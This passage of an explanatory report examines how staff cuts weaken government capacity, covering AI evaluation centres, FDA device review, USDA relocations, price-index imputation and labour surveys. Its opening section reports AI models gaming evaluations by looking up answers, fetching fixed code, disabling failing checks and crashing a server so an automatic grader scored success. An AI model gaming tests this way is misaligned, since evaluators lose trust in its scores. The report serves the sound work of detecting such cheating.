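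Spotting a model that has cheated is the best documented of these skills, thanks to NIST's own staff. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* described how the American centre, then called CAISI, had used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Some models had looked up walkthroughs for security puzzles online. In programming tests, some had fetched a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair, and others had switched off the checks that would have failed them. In one of the centre's internal tests, models had to exploit a particular known weakness in a server. Some crashed the server with a generic attack instead, and the automatic grader counted that as a success.

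Hamin and Edelman report this kind of cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from the internal test. On two public benchmarks, they report each kind of cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs, also as lower bounds. Those smaller shares would hardly affect a comparison between models, but a share of almost 5% could change the order of two models with similar scores.

By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built. The *Background* section of NIST's full write-up sets aside whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, because a valid measurement depends on the evaluator's intent. A reader who doesn't know that intent can't apply the definition. For example, crashing a server would be the right answer in a test of whether a model can disrupt a service, but could be cheating in a different test.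 If a test's designer leaves without explaining what each task was for, a successor may read the transcript carefully and still approve an invalid result.

Designers can write that explanation down. Hamin and Edelman did, and they also advise evaluators to review transcripts with the help of AI tools, close loopholes in the tasks, state the rules clearly in the prompt, and agree on what a model may use in each benchmark. The centre's website still featured their post after the centre was renamed CAISSI, so new staff can start from it.

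A list of known tricks will not cover new ones, though. In an experiment cited in NIST's write-up, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution existed. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. The company Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% once someone thought to block a website where models had been looking up answers.

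Judging whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up also takes experience. A new employee can use a checklist to look for refusals, broken tools and exhausted budgets, and to confirm that a known correct solution gets full marks. But a checklist cannot easily convey the sense that a score is odd for that kind of model. One British group in Collins's study built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up. The group knew that something was wrong, whereas an inexperienced evaluator with a faulty set-up gets a plausible number and has no obvious reason to look further.

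When experienced staff leave, the government also loses their working relationships with developers. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing. A successor can inherit a list of contacts but has to earn the trust that gets a frank answer about an unreleased model. The successor also needs to know what to ask, because developers are no more obliged to volunteer awkward details than the rival laboratories Collins studied were.

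Some of this knowledge may belong to a team more than to any one member. According to Taber's (2013) review of a later book by Collins, Collins holds that an important form of tacit knowledge is collective, and that individuals draw on it through contact with others. If Collins is right, the people who stay after a cut also become less able, because they have lost the colleagues who used to question their results.

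### Who leaves depends on the method of cutting

When an agency must cut a fifth of its staff, deciding which work to drop and then choosing which posts to cut takes months. The quicker methods select people by a rule that has little to do with the work.

Dismissing probationary employees removes recent hires. At an agency that only recently started recruiting AI specialists, those hires are often the specialists, as Frazier warned about NIST.

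Buyouts and early retirement appeal most to staff who are close to a pension, and those staff have the longest experience of the agency's work. NIST's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025, plus 65 contractors and guest researchers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that spring that more than a fifth of the federal employees had left through a government-wide resignation offer and NIST's own schemes. Matthew Scholl, the division's chief, who had joined the agency in 2004, left along with Tim Hall, head of the security testing and validation group, David Ferraiolo, head of the secure systems group, and about ten others.

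Nick Reese, who worked on emerging technology at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the division, and Scholl in particular, with getting the government to take the threat from quantum computers seriously before others were paying attention. He expected the subject to need new champions. This influence is hard to hand over because it depends on years of working with particular officials.

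The division's cryptography team fared much better. It lost one person, and somebody familiar with the matter called it "very solid" and said it was already working on the next set of algorithms. It also had many outside collaborators. Staff across the division had the same offers, but losses differed between teams, so a figure for the whole division is a poor guide to the state of any one team. A team can also withstand a loss better when its skills are common in universities than when they exist mainly inside the government. AI evaluators have colleagues at universities and companies, but few outsiders have worked with the centre's unreleased models or unpublished tests.

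### The FDA's device centre

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went through both kinds of loss within a year. Its Center for Devices and Radiological Health decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States, including a growing number that contain AI.

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees at the FDA's device center. According to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*, the cuts reduced the teams that regulate AI and digital health, and those dismissed included AI researchers and staff with doctorates who helped evaluate imaging devices. The office for neurological and physical medicine devices lost about twenty people, some of whom had been reviewing brain implants made by Elon Musk's Neuralink and its potential competitors. The director of the FDA's AI-focused Digital Health Center of Excellence had also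 recently left.

AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade association, objected and asked the government to keep the FDA's specialists. Its president, Scott Whitaker, predicted that the FDA would otherwise have to give AI products to reviewers with no expertise in them, who would be slower and "potentially inappropriately conservative".

The FDA called many of the dismissed employees back, so the February figures overstate the permanent loss. A second round of dismissals in April removed regulatory, administrative and communications staff, and other employees then retired or resigned. Between September 2024 and January 2026 the FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce, more than 4,400 people, according to federal personnel data that the trade news site MedTech Dive obtained. Nobody has published an official figure for the device centre. It had 2,260 employees in 2024 and left the number out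 of its report for 2025. The news organisation ProPublica estimated in August 2025 that the centre had lost about 22% of its staff.

Training a new reviewer takes two to three years, according to Sean Boyd, who directed the centre's Office of Regulatory Programs until April 2025. A reviewer who starts in spring 2026 would be fully trained in 2028 or 2029. Experienced reviewers have to do the training, but one current reviewer told MedTech Dive that several divisions had lost all their team leads to industry.

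Companies have noticed the staff changes. Jason Brooke, a lawyer, described a client that met FDA staff before submitting a device and got advice on how to analyse its AI's performance. A year later, the agency had changed its expectations about performance targets. Another lawyer, Son Nguyen, said new staff had taken over some clients' applications midway and been more cautious than their predecessors, which fits Whitaker's prediction.

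These accounts come from lawyers whose clients found the changes inconvenient, and the later target may have been better. AI changes a lot in a year, so an experienced reviewer might also have changed the target. But a written record of the original advice does not preserve the reasoning behind it, and a newcomer who cannot reconstruct it has good reason to be cautious.

The centre's published figures show little decline in output. It authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024, and MedTech Dive reports that it was on course to meet its main targets for review times. Submissions rose from 20,727 to 21,780, and warning letters and recall notices also increased. The only clear fall was in guidance documents, from 38 to 21, but that may reflect the administration's preference for less regulation.

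If ProPublica's estimate is right, each remaining employee had roughly twelve submissions to deal with, up from nine in 2024. Supporters of the cuts could reasonably conclude that the centre had people to spare, but there are also signs that staff worked longer hours and spent less time on each file. Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of the FDA's device inspectorate, said investigators were taking on extra work and might be burning out. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer, said letters telling companies what was wrong with their applications had become less detailed, so some companies could not respond properly.

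The cuts in support staff also explain part of the pattern. Boyd names the management and communication offices among the hardest hit, and the count of devices never included their work. Without these staff, investigators came back from trips with thousands of dollars on their credit cards and nobody to process their expenses. The total number of medical product inspections held steady, but fewer took place abroad.

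The steady number of authorisations rules out a collapse in output in the first year, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were right, because a wrongly approved device counts the same as a safe one. The count is also slow to reflect a loss of skill, since experienced staff had probably begun work on some of the 2025 authorisations before they left. A better check would be for senior reviewers to decide a sample of old and new cases again without seeing the first decision. An AI testing centre could do the same with its transcripts.

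### Two agencies sent to Kansas City

The FDA case is too recent to show a full recovery or a lasting decline, but an older case at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) shows the longer-term effects of losing staff. In June 2019 the department announced that it would move most posts at two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City region, and gave staff about four months to move or leave. One agency, the Economic Research Service (ERS), publishes research and forecasts on farming and food. The other, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), awards about $2 billion a year in grants.

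The move comes close to a natural experiment because it removed a large share of the staff almost at once, for reasons unrelated to their job performance, while the agencies' duties stayed the same. But there was no comparable agency that stayed put, the pandemic arrived six months later, and both agencies had been shrinking since before 2018. *Agency Relocations* (2022) examines the results for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table gives GAO's counts of permanent full-time staff at the end of each fiscal year, 30 September, which was also the date the move took effect in 2019.

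| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS, all staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| ERS, more than two years at the agency | 229 | 177 | 88 | 83 |
| ERS, economists | 165 | 131 | 129 | 168 |
| NIFA, all staff | 288 | 197 | 183 | 246 |
| NIFA, more than two years at the agency | 236 | 165 | 56 | 51 |

By September 2021, ERS was only 10% smaller than before the move and had slightly more economists, but it had 64% fewer staff with more than two years' service. At NIFA, total staff fell by 15% and experienced staff by 78%. An official who looked only at headcount would have seen an agency nearly back to normal. Measuring experience by years at the agency, however, ignores what recruits had learned in earlier jobs.

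USDA's Economic Research Service published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, and its officials attributed the fall to the loss of staff. The number of journal articles dropped by more than half, according to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), a summary of GAO's findings. The number of research reports returned to about its earlier level in 2021.

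The number of outlook reports, which cover the short-term prospects for crops and other commodities, did not fall. The law requires the agency to publish them, and managers put them first. But according to an internal Economic Research Service document from September 2019, most outlook reports would be shorter if key staff left before new ones were trained, with fewer special articles, fewer charts and no tables in some versions. When Government Executive (2019) asked about the document, a spokesperson replied that all mandatory reports were on track for publication. Both statements could be true, because a shortened report still counts as a report. The document was a forecast, however, and does not show how many reports were actually shortened.

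In *USDA Research Integrity and Capacity* (2020), the USDA Office of Inspector General found no case in which a policy change had affected the publication of research between 2017 and 2019. However, it could not fully assess the effects because it could not establish how many publications there had been. An agency that wants to measure the effects of a cut needs to start counting before the cut happens.

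NIFA's experience shows how much can depend on a few people. It lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal year 2019. By 31 March 2020, none of that year's 454 formula grants to universities and states had received a payment. By the same date in the three previous years, between a third and nearly all had. The delay was short because NIFA could borrow five budget staff who knew the work from another agency in the department. It finished hiring replacements in March, and almost all the grants had been paid by the end of May. Competitive grants took a median of 235 days instead of 205, but the next year's proposals took less time than those in any of the previous five years.

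Losing senior staff can also slow the hiring of replacements. ERS went from 32 managers and supervisors to 20 in two years, and officials told GAO that the two agencies had too few managers to make hiring decisions.

The department had forecast in briefing papers that 65% to 75% of ERS employees would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area, but its economic analysis assumed that nobody would. GAO later recommended that both agencies write down plans for replacing key staff. In March 2025, GAO still listed these recommendations and its six others as open.

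USDA is now moving staff again. *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reports that the department has not studied how many people it will lose this time, although its internal data show it is preparing for considerable turnover. The department says that most staff asked to move will do so. Employees call that figure inflated because people who don't intend to move lose nothing by saying yes (Heckman, 2026, *USDA employees dispute 'inflated' claim that most staff asked to relocate will*).

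### Does turnover bring fresh skills?

Defenders of staff cuts can point to ERS's later recovery. By fiscal year 2023, it was publishing more reports a year than before the move, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk*. It had added new products and still ranked third in the world among more than 2,500 institutions for agricultural economics research. Staff morale also recovered. ERS's score on an index of engagement and satisfaction fell from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019, then rose to 79 in 2021. NIFA's score went from 45 to 20 to 70 in the same years. NIFA officials found that permanent remote jobs seemed to attract more candidates.

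Some of these figures should be treated with caution. The American Statistical Association counts 78 reports for 2023, while the Economic Research Service's *ERS Annual Report FY 2022* gives 161 for the year before, so the two counts evidently use different definitions of a report. A ranking based on years of publications would also be slow to show a temporary decline. But no available measure shows that the new staff did worse work once they had settled in, and people who expected permanent damage to the agency's output were wrong.

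ERS had advantages that another agency might lack. The department had planned to keep 76 of its 329 posts in the Washington area, and 83 people with more than two years' service were still there in 2021, so most recruits had an experienced colleague to learn from. Universities train many agricultural economists, and much of the method is published in journals. Even so, ERS took about two years to recover and did less research during that time.

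AI develops quickly enough that a testing centre could miss several generations of models in the two years it took to rebuild its team.

Recent skills are also more valuable because the field moves quickly. Someone who arrives this year from a frontier laboratory may know ways of getting a model to perform tasks that nobody in government has tried, and long service matters less when the methods are only a few years old. This is a good reason to hire but a poor reason to dismiss the newest staff, and recruits still lose the help of their most experienced colleagues when those colleagues accept buyouts.

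NIFA's budget office is probably a better guide than the economists at ERS to what a small testing centre would lose. The American centre probably has a few dozen people at most to cover cyber security, biology, chemistry, elicitation and dealings with half a dozen companies. It may have only one or two people with some of those skills, and if they leave together, there may be no sister agency to lend replacements.

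## What happens to official statistics when an office cannot collect enough data?

A statistical office that loses staff can usually keep publishing on time by estimating the observations it no longer collects. In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) ran short of price collectors and cut back data collection for the consumer price index (CPI), the country's best-known measure of inflation, but it still published the index every month until a government shutdown that October. The CPI has little to do with AI, but BLS and its sister agencies also produce the figures that show what AI is doing to jobs, and those figures can go wrong in the same ways.

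### How BLS fills in a missing price

Each month BLS collects roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services and 8,000 rents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). It divides the country into 32 areas and consumer spending into 243 kinds of item, which gives 7,776 combinations, or cells. Electricity in and around Philadelphia is one cell. BLS calculates the average price change in each cell, then averages those changes, giving more weight to cells where people spend more.

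Some prices are always missing, because a shop refuses to answer or has run out of the item. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, BLS normally fills these gaps with home-cell imputation, which assumes that a missing price moved in line with the prices BLS did collect for similar items in the same area. Suppose a Philadelphia bakery charged $4.00 for a loaf last month but is closed for repairs when the collector calls. If other bread prices in the area rose by 1% on average, BLS records $4.04.

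If BLS has no usable price for that kind of item in that area, the method fails and BLS uses different-cell imputation instead. It borrows the price change from the same item in other areas, or from related items in the same area, according to a note in Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025). If that fails too, BLS carries the last price forward unchanged.

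Suppose a loaf of bread cost $5.00 in a city last month. Local bread prices have since risen 6%, so the loaf now costs $5.30, but nobody collected bread prices there. BLS uses prices from other areas instead, where bread rose 2%, so it records the loaf at $5.10 and the city's bread inflation at 2% instead of 6%.

If a collector gets the real price a month later and it is still $5.30, the index will show a rise of 3.9% in a month when the price did not change, because it is recording inflation it missed earlier. If BLS has stopped collecting prices in that city altogether, the index may never record that inflation.

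The error affects the national figure much less. If the city accounts for 1% of the country's spending on bread, the error lowers national bread inflation by 0.04 percentage points that month. Such errors largely cancel out when some cities are above the borrowed figure and others are below it, but they add up if the places without collectors tend to differ from the rest in the same direction.

### The cuts of 2025

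In April 2025 BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. It also suspended an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas where it collects prices. BLS said publicly that it needed to match its workload to its resources, but an email to economists attributed the cutback to "a staffing shortage", according to the Associated Press' *Inflation data threatened by government hiring freeze as tariffs loom*. The article linked the cutback to the Trump administration's hiring freeze. Former officials told Axios for *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* that people who collect survey data change jobs often, so a freeze soon leaves an agency short of them even if it dismisses nobody.

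The effect on imputation was large. The table shows different-cell imputation as a share of all imputed prices in the goods and services survey.

| Month | Different-cell share of imputed prices |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 8% |
| February 2025 | 9% |
| May 2025 | 30% |
| June 2025 | 35% |
| July 2025 | 32% |
| August 2025 | 36% |
| October 2025 | No data (shutdown) |
| December 2025 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 40% |
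| October 2026 | 38% |

Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) gives the figures for February, July and August 2025. A Reuters report published by KSL as *US consumer prices increase moderately in July; data quality concerns rising* gives those for June 2024 and for May and June 2025. Later figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026). BLS called the cutback temporary, but a year and a half later the share was still about four times its February 2025 level.

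These percentages are shares of the imputed prices, but many people misread them as shares of all prices in the index. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in June 2025 that "almost a third of the prices" in the index were guesses (reposted in Sløk (2025), *CPI Data Quality Declining*), when BLS still collected most prices directly. Deep News' *Growing Concerns as U.S. CPI "Estimation Ratio" Surges to 36%* (2025) cites Omair Sharif, who runs the research firm Inflation Insights, as estimating that BLS imputed about 19% of CPI prices. If he was counting every kind of imputation, the different-cell method supplied about 7% of all prices in August 2025 (36% of 19%).

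The different-cell share can also rise while the data improve. If collectors recovered half of the prices that BLS had been imputing from the home cell, and none of the others, fewer prices would be missing but the share would rise from 36% to 53%. BLS would need to publish the total number of imputed prices beside the share for outsiders to tell whether the data had improved or worsened.

### A smaller sample and a skewed one

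Losing 15% of a sample increases sampling error by about 8.5%. Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from observing only some prices, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. With 85% of the sample left, the error is 1/√0.85, or about 1.085, times what it was, so a margin of plus or minus 0.20 points becomes 0.217. An office would have to lose three-quarters of its sample to double the error. This arithmetic assumes that the office drops observations at random and that each one counts equally, which is only roughly true of the CPI.

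Imputation can also bias an estimate, and a larger sample does not fix this. The bias arises when the missing prices follow a different pattern from the prices used to replace them. *Simulation Study to Compare Imputation at the ELI-PSU Level versus the ITEM-AREA* (Sheidu 2019), a BLS research paper, describes when this happens. If prices go missing by chance, the collected prices are representative. If small shops answer less often than large ones, BLS can still get a good estimate by filling in small shops' prices from other small shops. But if shops stop answering because they have just raised their prices sharply, BLS cannot detect the error from the collected data or remove it by imputation.

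Sheidu also tested how well imputation recovers prices. He took prices that BLS had collected between 2015 and 2017, deleted some at random, filled them in, and compared the results with the originals. For items priced monthly, the correlation between the imputed and true price changes was 0.95 with 5% of prices deleted and 0.90 with 15% deleted. He concluded that BLS was better off filling gaps from a narrow group of items and places than from a broader one, although the broader group gave less bias when prices were missing purely by chance. Different-cell imputation draws on an even broader group, so its accuracy depends even more on whether prices elsewhere move with the missing ones.

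The Bureau of Labor Statistics maintains in its *Notice of CPI collection reductions* (2025) that the cutback has had "minimal impact" on the overall index. Its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) describes a supporting simulation, in which staff recalculated annual inflation for the 77 months from January 2019 to May 2025 without data from Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo. The result differed from the published rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average. After rounding, it was the same in 52 months, a tenth of a point higher in 14 and a tenth lower in 11.

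The simulation is good evidence that dropping three mid-sized cities does not push national inflation up or down. It is weaker evidence about the cutback as a whole because it left out the 15% reduction in the other 72 areas, which removed many more prices. The average effect is small partly because high and low months offset each other. In about a third of the months, the published rate would have changed by a tenth of a point, which is enough for investors to react.

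Like the agency, most of the outside economists Reuters consulted in August 2025 did not expect the new mix of methods to bias the index, but they worried that it would make the index more volatile. Alan Detmeister, an inflation economist at UBS, thought the overall effect of the substitutions was unclear and was more concerned that the number of prices collected had been falling for a decade. Non-response is worst in rents, where researchers have checked directly for bias. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026), in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*, found that about 40% of the housing survey's sample did not respond, and that these tenants differed from the others in ways the BLS method ignores. This could in theory have caused a large bias, but rent inflation came out much the same when they tried other reasonable methods.

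Missing data probably harms detailed figures more than national averages. BLS warned that indexes for particular cities and items might become more volatile, but did not measure by how much. A national average can stay accurate while the figures for Buffalo, or for one kind of repair service, become too noisy to use. This loss of detail matters for tracking AI because its early effects on work are likely to be concentrated in a few occupations, age groups and cities.

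### The month with no prices

The shutdown did more visible harm than the staff shortage. Congress had not passed a budget, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was not allowed to work. It collected no prices between 1 October and 12 November 2025, according to its page *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys (CE) and Consumer Price Index*. Collectors could not gather October prices afterwards because they needed all their time for November.

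BLS collected no rent data for October, so it had nothing from which to impute that month's rents. As a last resort, it carried old rents forward, and the official figures therefore showed no change in rents that month. This held down the published rate of rent inflation until April 2026, when collectors returned to the homes they had missed. The November report showed underlying inflation at a four-year low, and Bloomberg Government's *‘Swiss Cheese’ CPI Report Raises Doubts About US Price Data* (2025) reported that economists agreed "something was off".

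The gap in the October 2025 data also left BLS with no overall 12-month inflation rate to publish for October 2026, because an annual rate compares a month with the same month of the previous year (The Rational Moderate, *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year*, 2026).

Old computer systems and a shortage of staff also limited the repair. The shutdown had interrupted the household spending survey that BLS uses to weight each item. In May 2026 a panel of business economists advised the agency to choose a simple fix, because more accurate ones would take staff away from current work and might delay publication. A second panel, from the Committee on National Statistics, pointed out that the agency's systems made it hard to fill in past data. It suggested giving households their spending diaries well in advance, so that they could keep recording during a shutdown.

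### Thirteen agencies

BLS is one of 13 principal statistical agencies in the US government. In December 2025, the American Statistical Association reported that most of them had lost 20–30% of their staff that year. Those who left included senior managers who trained newer employees, specialists in survey methods, and recent hires with up-to-date skills. Because of lost staff and cancelled contracts, agencies had delayed, suspended or dropped products and published less detail.

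Money had been short for much longer. Eight of the agencies had lost at least 16% of their purchasing power since 2009, under presidents of both parties, while Congress gave them more to do. The association also criticised Donald Trump for dismissing Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner, on 1 August 2025 after accusing her without evidence of manipulating the jobs figures. The dismissal was political pressure, which would have been just as serious at a fully staffed agency. The share of American adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June to 52% in September, and the dismissal may have contributed to that fall.

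By mid-2026, all 13 federal statistical agencies had fewer staff than in January 2025. Six had lost at least a third of their workforce and two had lost more than two-thirds, according to *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies* (Crosby and Pierson, 2026). Only six agencies had permanent heads. The Social Security Administration's statistical office had lost nearly 70% of its staff. The agency that counts crops and livestock had lost nearly 40% and faced another relocation.

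The education statistics centre came closest to closing. In March 2025 the Education Department dismissed most of the centre's staff, cutting it from roughly 100 employees to about three. Contractors had always done much of the centre's data collection, but government staff still have to specify the work, check it and approve the results for release.

According to the same update, the pace of change slowed in 2026. Several agencies started hiring again, though usually for only a few posts, and some introduced new products. Apart from the education centre, most kept releasing their statistics regularly. As at the relocated agriculture agencies, managers seem to have protected the regular releases first. The American Statistical Association's report of continued output is more convincing because it campaigns for these agencies and has an interest in showing them in difficulty.

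### Britain's Labour Force Survey

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lost the use of its Labour Force Survey without any comparable cut. The survey asks households about their work and is the source of the official unemployment rate. About half of the households ONS approached took part in the early 2010s, but only about 17% did by the autumn of 2023. In October 2023 ONS judged the results too unreliable to publish and suspended its main estimates. It published figures projected from tax and benefit records instead, then brought the survey back in February 2024 with a warning about its quality.

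For more than a year afterwards, the Bank of England had to set interest rates without knowing how many people were in work. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, compared the survey with tax records and estimated that the survey had missed about 930,000 workers. If that is right, part of Britain's reported rise in people outside the workforce never happened. The likely cause is the kind of bias Sheidu describes. People in work had apparently become less likely to answer than people without jobs, and the adjustments ONS made for age, sex and region could not correct for that.

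Public reluctance explains part of the decline. Response rates have fallen in most rich countries, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US rates had been falling for two decades before the 2025 cuts. People screen their calls, and the pandemic stopped interviewers from knocking on doors. Funding also matters, because an office can recover some of the lost responses by paying for more interviewers, more visits and larger samples. ONS enlarged the survey's sample during the pandemic but ended the increase in July 2023, three months before the suspension.

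But other countries faced the same reluctance and kept their labour surveys going. In June 2025 Sir Robert Devereux, a former head of the Department for Work and Pensions, published a review of ONS that the government had helped to commission. He blamed the problems with its economic statistics mainly on the office's own performance. Senior managers had favoured new and ambitious projects over the routine work of producing core figures. Planning and budgeting were weak, and leaders were reluctant to hear bad news. ONS had expected to switch from the Labour Force Survey to an online replacement in 2024, but the replacement ran late and the old survey deteriorated in the meantime.

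The three causes call for different remedies. Extra money would have paid for interviewers but would not have made managers listen to the staff who saw the response rate falling. Better management might have led ONS to restore face-to-face interviews sooner, though it would not have made people answer the door. In the American price index, the staff shortage directly caused the missing cities, but the long fall in response rates has other causes and would have continued without the hiring freeze.

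ONS had also lost expertise earlier, when it moved its headquarters from London to Newport in Wales in the 2000s and about nine in ten of the London staff stayed behind. The economist Sir Charles Bean, who reviewed Britain's economic statistics for the government in 2016, found that the office had still not fully recovered. The Economic Research Service needed only about two years to recover from its move to Kansas City.

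### Official surveys of AI

The American Statistical Association notes that policymakers want reliable measures of AI's economic and social effects. Policymakers are asking the same agencies that have lost staff to produce them. No country has a single survey that covers the subject. Governments have added questions about AI to existing surveys of firms, and researchers look for AI's effects on jobs in surveys that predate the technology.

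In the United States, the most timely source on firms' use of AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau, another of the 13 agencies, sends it to a sample of about 1.2 million firms and publishes results every two weeks. The survey has included a question about AI since September 2023, when fewer than 4% of firms said they used it. By the autumn of 2025, about 10% did. The Census Bureau then changed the question, which had covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Many firms took that wording to exclude writing emails or screening job applicants. The new version covers any business function, and the measured rate rose to about 17%.

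The new question is better, but its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Most of that jump comes from the change in wording, and an analyst who joined the two sets of results would see a sudden boom in AI that did not occur. Offices normally deal with this by asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a few months to calculate a conversion factor. That overlap takes money and staff time, and an office short of both will be tempted to skip it.

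The Annual Business Survey covers technology in more depth but is slow. Its 2018 round asked about AI use in 2017, and researchers who analysed answers from some 850,000 firms found that fewer than 6% used any. They published their study in 2023, after ChatGPT's release had changed what the question meant. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which runs the survey with the Census Bureau, is also one of the 13 agencies that have shrunk.

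European offices have kept longer consistent series. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In Britain, the share in a fortnightly ONS business survey rose from 9% to 23% between September 2023 and September 2025. These rates are not directly comparable with the American ones because the questions differ and the European figures leave out the smallest firms.

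AI's effect on jobs is harder to measure. The main American source is the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month and produces the unemployment rate. The shutdown stopped this survey too, and October 2025 is the only month without an unemployment rate since the monthly series began in 1948.

The survey is large enough to estimate a national rate, but not rates for the groups that AI may affect first. It reaches roughly one American household in 2,200. If there are 200,000 software developers in their early twenties, about 90 of them will be in the sample, and fewer will answer. A count of 90 has a standard error of around 11%, so the true number could easily be 20% higher or lower. If a tenth of those developers lost their jobs, a single month's survey could not detect it. Combining several months adds less precision than separate samples would, because the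 survey interviews the same households repeatedly.

### Payroll records and AI companies' usage data

Private companies hold much larger sets of data. ADP, the biggest American payroll company, processes the pay of more than 25 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used ADP's records to follow millions of them month by month. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs in the same firms. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale University examined the Current Population Survey and found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole. The two findings can both be right, because the Yale team 
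examined the mix of occupations across the whole workforce, which a fall among a small group of young workers would barely affect.

Payroll data show who has a job but not whether the employer uses AI, so researchers use data from the AI companies. Anthropic has published an Economic Index since February 2025. The first edition classified about a million conversations with its model Claude and found that people in roughly 36% of occupations used it for at least a quarter of their tasks. Software work made up more than a third of use. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a similar study of ChatGPT, in which about 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

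AI companies' records capture what people did with chatbots, within days and for millions of users. No government survey could produce this, because a firm's manager may not know which tasks the staff give to a chatbot, and employees may not remember or may prefer not to admit it.

AI companies' usage data have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Each company sees only its own customers. Claude attracts programmers, so the share of software work in its index overstates the share in AI use generally, and OpenAI's study covered personal accounts but not those that businesses pay for. Conversations also don't show what happened next, such as whether the user finished early or the employer hired one fewer person. Each company decides what to count and when to publish, as it does with safety data on its own products. The Yale researchers asked all the leading developers to release usage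 data in a comparable form because so few did.

A private series often needs an official one to show how its customers differ from the whole population. Suppose a payroll company draws 60% of its customers from the technology industry, where half of firms use AI, and 40% from other industries, where a tenth do. Its raw data will show that 34% of firms use AI. If technology firms are only 10% of all firms in the country, the true figure is 14%. The company can correct its estimate by giving technology firms less weight, but to do so it needs the 10% figure, which comes from a government register of businesses.

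In the autumn of 2025, an index from Ramp, which provides company payment cards, showed that over 40% of its business customers paid for AI tools, while the US Census Bureau's rate was about 10%. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new technology than the average firm, which probably explains much of the gap. The Census question was also too narrow. Only a survey that samples from all firms can show how much of the difference comes from Ramp's customers.

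ADP makes such a correction every year. It adjusts its monthly employment report to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, in which BLS counts nearly every job in the country from unemployment insurance records. In September 2025 the adjustment lowered that month's estimate of job growth by 43,000 and helped turn it into a loss of 32,000. Without the official count, ADP would not have known that its estimate was too high. Anthropic also relies on government data. It sorts conversations using O*NET, the Labor Department's database of the tasks in each occupation, and uses population figures to compare places. If the department let the database go out of date, the index would sort new kinds of work into old categories.

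Reweighting by industry cannot correct every difference between a payroll company's customers and other firms. If its technology customers are growing faster than other technology firms, the estimate will still be too high after the industry shares are corrected. An official survey can detect that error because it includes firms that don't use any payroll company.

Private owners can also withdraw their data. For years, the Federal Reserve received detailed weekly payroll data from ADP and used them to check the official jobs figures. According to press reports from autumn 2025, ADP stopped supplying the data around the end of that August, shortly after a Fed governor mentioned them in a speech. The Fed had therefore lost its best substitute for the official jobs figures by the time the shutdown began and BLS stopped publishing them.

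## Are problems found later when fewer people are looking?

A statistical office can estimate a missing price from other prices. A car regulator cannot use estimates to find a faulty airbag, nor can an AI institute use them to find faults in a model it has not tested. If the regulator or the institute has too few staff, a fault may do harm for longer before anyone in government knows about it. Detection delay is the time between a problem's first appearance and its discovery by the body responsible for finding it. Two small mathematical models show how this delay depends on staffing, and why the same cut can severely impair one office and hardly affect another.

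### Random checks

Suppose an office oversees N systems and has enough staff to examine k of them each month, chosen at random. Each system has a k/N chance of being examined in a given month, so a fault goes unchecked for N/k months on average. In the table, the office starts by checking 20 of 100 systems a month, then cuts its checks by a quarter, then takes on 50 more systems.

| Checks a month | Systems | Average wait | Chance that a fault is still undiscovered after a year |
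|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 months | 7% |
| 15 | 100 | 6.7 months | 14% |
| 15 | 150 | 10 months | 28% |

The average time to find a fault rises by a third after the cut, but the share of faults that go undetected for a year doubles. That share doubles again when the number of systems grows.

This arithmetic assumes that the office ignores what it checked last month, that one check always reveals the fault, and that nobody else reports it first. The second assumption is less likely to hold when staff are inexperienced. If a check finds the fault with probability p, the average wait is N/(kp). If an office goes from 20 checks a month with an 80% success rate to 15 with a 60% success rate, the average wait rises from 6.3 months to 11.1.

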